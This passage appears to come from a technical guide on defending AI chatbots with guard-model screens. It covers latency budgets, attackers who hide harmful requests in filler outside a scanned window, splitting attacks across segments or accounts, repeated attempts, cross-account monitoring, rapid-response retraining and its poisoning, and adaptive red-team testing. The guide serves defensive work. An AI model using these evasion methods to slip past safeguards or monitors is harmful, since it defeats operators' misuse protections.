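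3. Work out how much time is available. If the application can hold back the answer, this is the delay budget plus the time the protected model needs to produce its first word.
4. For each range of lengths, choose the most thorough scan that fits. If none does, add hardware, shorten the overlap or use a probe to select prompts for a closer check.
5. Decide what happens when a scan misses its deadline. Letting the prompt through would reward an attacker for adding filler.

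The operator should also track how many live prompts exceed the inline limit, because the guard model's scores may not show when text has been cut off. Laya's average confidence was 0.57 whether its input included the relevant passage or the software had cut that passage off.

Suppose the delay budget is 100 milliseconds and the GPU again handles 16 segments in 60 milliseconds. If the guard model has to finish before the protected model starts, there is time for only one round. The shares below are invented and are based on average lengths of 1,000, 6,000 and 32,000 tokens.

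| Prompt length | Share of prompts | Share of all tokens | What fits in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 tokens | 92% | 42% | Every segment, with half overlap |
| 4,001 to 8,000 | 5% | 14% | Every segment, without overlap |
| Over 8,000 | 3% | 44% | Only part of the prompt, in most cases |

The longest 3% of prompts contain almost half the text, so they largely determine how much hardware the operator needs. They also take the protected model longest to read. Scanning a 32,000-token prompt in 63 segments takes 240 milliseconds, which is well over the budget if the scan runs first. But the protected model takes 900 milliseconds to produce its first word, so the operator can scan the entire prompt inline during that time without delaying the answer.

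## What happens when attackers adapt

If a screen scores only the last 512 tokens of a prompt, an attacker can discover this from a handful of verdicts and put the harmful request earlier. Such a screen can still stop someone who copies a padded prompt from the internet and sends it unchanged, but it is much less effective against an adaptive attacker, who changes the prompt in response to how the screen behaves.

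### Requests outside the trailing window

If attackers move the request away from the end of the prompt, defenders can screen the whole prompt, using a guard model that scores every segment or a probe that reads every position. This takes more computation and raises more false alarms. It also can't make the guard model better at recognising harm, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested often missed harmful requests even without filler.

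An operator who can't score every segment could score a random selection from each prompt, so that no position is reliably safe for the attacker. Suppose a request is hidden in one segment of a 32,000-token prompt with 63 segments. If the guard model scores 16 segments and always detects the request when it is in one of them, the screen misses the request about 75% of the time. An attacker who sends the prompt four times has a 99.6% chance of getting it through at least once.

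But those four attempts also have a 69% chance of raising at least one flag, and ten attempts have a 95% chance. Random scoring is a weak way to block a single request, but it is fairly good for detecting someone who keeps trying, provided the operator counts the flags.

### Harm spread over several segments

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that scoring a prompt segment by segment can fail when no single segment contains enough evidence of an attack. One defence is a full-context check, in which a larger model reads the whole prompt at once. In Google's tests on conversations that turned malicious over several messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks than the probe with a ten-token window.

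Because no segment has been flagged, the operator needs another way to choose which prompts the larger model checks. The operator could send it every prompt above a certain length, a random sample, or any prompt in which several segments have middling scores. The last option needs the fewest checks, but it works only if each piece looks at least slightly suspicious. Filler can also dilute the attack again, although this seems to affect the most capable models less.

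Another defence is to read the answer together with the prompt, as Anthropic's joint classifier does, since the protected model often reassembles the scattered pieces when it answers. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack both this classifier and the older system, which classifies prompts and answers separately. The testers found 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries against the joint classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the older system.

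That halves the rate, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the joint classifier would do this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The time testers spent also suggests that the joint classifier is harder to break. Four jailbreaks of the older system worked on all eight forbidden questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one jailbreak of the joint classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

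Neither defence helps if a user splits a harmful task across separate conversations so that each prompt and answer looks ordinary. The operator can then detect the task only by comparing conversations.

### Repeated attempts

Even a yes-or-no verdict helps an attacker who can keep trying. If a screen catches 95% of an attacker's attempts and each attempt is independent, the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting at least one of 20 attempts through.

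| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 500 | Almost 100% |

Real attackers learn from each verdict, so their chances can rise faster than this. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had defeated leading deployed classifiers but set off many flags.

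An operator can reveal less to attackers by giving the same short refusal for every blocked prompt, without the score or the segment that triggered it. This slows an attacker's search for a prompt that gets through but can't stop it, because the attacker still learns whether the protected model answered. It also means that an honest user whose 40-page contract is blocked can't tell which page caused the refusal. Letting users appeal to a person helps them without giving attackers instant feedback.

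The operator can also suspend accounts that are flagged too often. If the service suspends an account after five flags, the attacker in the table has a 23% chance of succeeding first. With ten accounts, the chance is back to 92%.

A strict limit also catches innocent users. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts a month to a screen with a 0.1% false positive rate has about a 0.4% chance of being flagged five times. For a security engineer whose harmless prompts trigger the screen 1% of the time, the chance is 97%. Having a person review the account after five flags is safer than suspending it automatically.

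### Monitoring across requests and accounts

A screen that judges each prompt separately does not consider a user's earlier attempts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the alternative, a stateful defence, which examines a user's past queries and answers together and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The paper notes that attackers may switch accounts to evade this defence.

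Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar earlier requests, whoever sent them. When one request looks suspicious enough, or a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews the related requests together.

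The researchers tested the monitor on cybersecurity exercises that an automated attacker had split among many accounts. They mixed these attacks with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One request at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped requests | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
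| 100 | One request at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped requests | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped at both levels of traffic, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. But a refusal rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 refusals in a million harmless conversations, far too many for a public chatbot. Both monitors also caught fewer campaigns when there was more harmless traffic, and a real service has much more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker had already completed others.

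Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and groups. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. Related requests sometimes landed in different groups, which delayed review, so the researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several groups.

To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Brown and colleagues say their monitor doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the requests can still hide the evidence.

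Grouping similar prompts could help with padded ones, but probably not if the software groups them by their full text. The filler would largely determine the numbers that represent each prompt, so the same request could be grouped with travel writing or tax law, depending on its filler. Grouping prompts by their highest-scoring segment should work better, though this seems to be untested.

An attacker whose accounts have nothing visible in common is a harder problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tests defences in this setting, including an idealised one that knows which requests belong to the same operation. No real operator has that information, but the comparison helps separate failures to link requests from failures to recognise harm. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of relying on a better classifier for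 each one.

### Retraining on observed attacks

Operators also learn from flags and later reviews which attacks got through. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed an approach they called rapid response, in which operators expect some jailbreaks to succeed and focus on quickly blocking others of the same kind.

The method starts with a successful jailbreak that the operator has found, for example by checking the protected model's answers. For each jailbreak strategy, a language model writes about 1,000 variants that apply it to other harmful requests. The operator fine-tunes the guard model on these variants and a similar number of ordinary prompts, then adjusts the threshold so that the system refuses about as many ordinary prompts as before.

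The researchers tried six jailbreak strategies on three protected models. After the guard model trained on variants of one example per strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell more than 240-fold. The success rate of altered versions that the guard model had not seen fell more than 15-fold.

When the researchers trained the guard model on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the original and altered strategies. Training with 1,000 variants per strategy lowered the rate to about 1.3%. They also wrote text-matching rules from the same examples, which worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered ones. A rule about position has the same weakness.

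The researchers took the altered attacks from their own list, so these attacks don't show what happens when attackers respond to the retraining. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it. The method depends on someone noticing the first jailbreak in time, and it offers little protection if a single answer can cause serious harm. None of the six strategies simply surrounds a plain request with noise or filler.

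Later systems automate more of this process. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes one that stores the jailbreaks it detects and keeps training its detector on them during use. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small guard model trained to recognise prompts unlike its training data and update itself on them. The model identified unfamiliar jailbreaks with an F1 of 96.1% and needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack. After the updates, its F1 on familiar prompts was 85%.

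AdaptiveGuard would probably have trouble detecting a harmful request inside ordinary prose. To detect unfamiliar prompts, it averages the model's states over all the tokens, so a few harmful words in a long document would barely change the average.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most substantial results from a working product. Its system has updated the security company Sangfor's guard model since April 2026. A person confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. The system then generates about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, and keeps the most useful 50% to 70%. It retrains the guard model on the data from every round so far, starting from the original base model.

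The table shows the guard model's F1 on six new threats, just before and just after the round that dealt with each one.

| New threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 |
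| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. In about its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

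These are the company's own figures, and most of the test prompts came from its traffic. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on reproductions of three published attacks, which is better evidence that the guard model had generalized beyond Sangfor's examples. In the same tests, AdaptiveGuard never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked ordinary. A padded request in plain words could go unnoticed for the same reason.

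The harmless half of the training data prevents the guard model from blocking everything that resembles the new attack. Sangfor's model wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts before any retraining and 1.7% after the role-play round. For padded jailbreaks, an operator could train the guard model on harmful requests and matching harmless ones in the same filler, and vary their position so that the model doesn't learn to detect harmful requests only where the first attacker put them.

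Attackers can also target the retraining itself. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that tainted samples can corrupt the retrained classifier. The paper also reports that Anthropic uses rapid response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each new threat, partly to prevent such corruption. Their system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't learn from an attack that develops over a long conversation.

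### Testing with adaptive attackers

A fixed test grid can't measure how well the screen works against someone who studies it and tries to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

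For two of the defences, attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants broke the defences in every scenario they attempted, including those where the fixed attacks never worked.

Probes also need to be tested against attackers who adapt. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reviews research in which attackers with access to a model's internals got past leading defences that read its hidden states. Most users of a commercial chatbot don't have such access, but anyone can download an open model and study it.

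The people who built the screen tend to test the weaknesses they already have in mind, so at least some testers should come from outside the team. One group of outsiders may not be enough. In Anthropic's paid testing programme, nobody found a jailbreak that got the two-stage classifier to let through nearly fully detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts working outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

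A test report should state what the testers knew. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its final output. For a trailing window, the report should also say whether the testers knew the window's length and could choose where to put the request and the filler. A test that always puts the request at the end can't reveal the window's main weakness, which is that it misses requests placed earlier in the prompt.

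A result of "no successful attacks" means little without the number of attempts. Testers should report the total queries, the hours of work, the number of accounts and the success rate after, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. They should also state whether the service would have suspended their accounts. The earlier rule that a test of *n* prompts with no failures supports an upper bound of about 3 / *n* on the failure rate doesn't apply here, because attackers learn from each attempt, and attempt 10,001 may be much better than the first.

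Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power, reasoning that a defence isn't secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it. Any claim that a screen is robust should meet that standard. An operator who only wants to know how much a screen slows down casual attackers can test it with less computing power, as long as the operator limits any claims to those attackers.

An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the screen and the protected model then gives harmful help. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and 50 get past the screen. The protected model refuses 30 of those, gives vague or wrong answers to 15, and gives harmful help in 5. The screen's miss rate is 5%, but the attack success rate is 0.5%.

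The difference can be large because the disguise may also confuse the protected model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak techniques to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. In their testing, they counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

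The team should still report both rates. A more capable protected model might give useful answers to the 15 prompts that failed, so the screen's 5% miss rate still matters. People should also check the successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, to make sure the attacks got past the defence and weren't just mislabelled by the automatic grader.

The test shouldn't produce dangerous information. Brown and colleagues avoided this by treating ordinary security exercises as forbidden during the test, and a team could do the same with recipes for plum jam. A harmless stand-in tests how well the screen covers the prompt, but not how well the guard model recognises real requests for weapons or malware. Testing that requires a smaller test under tighter controls.

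The testers should work in an isolated system, tell the operator about any weakness before publishing, and keep working attack text out of the public report. UK AISI warned the affected companies in advance and withheld its attack text and code. For the overall evaluation plan, UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step process, and a UK AISI template turns them into questions for evaluators.

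The operator should fix the thresholds before the test starts and measure false positives at those thresholds. After repairing a weakness, the operator should bring in new testers, because a guard model retrained on the first group's attacks will do well on them.
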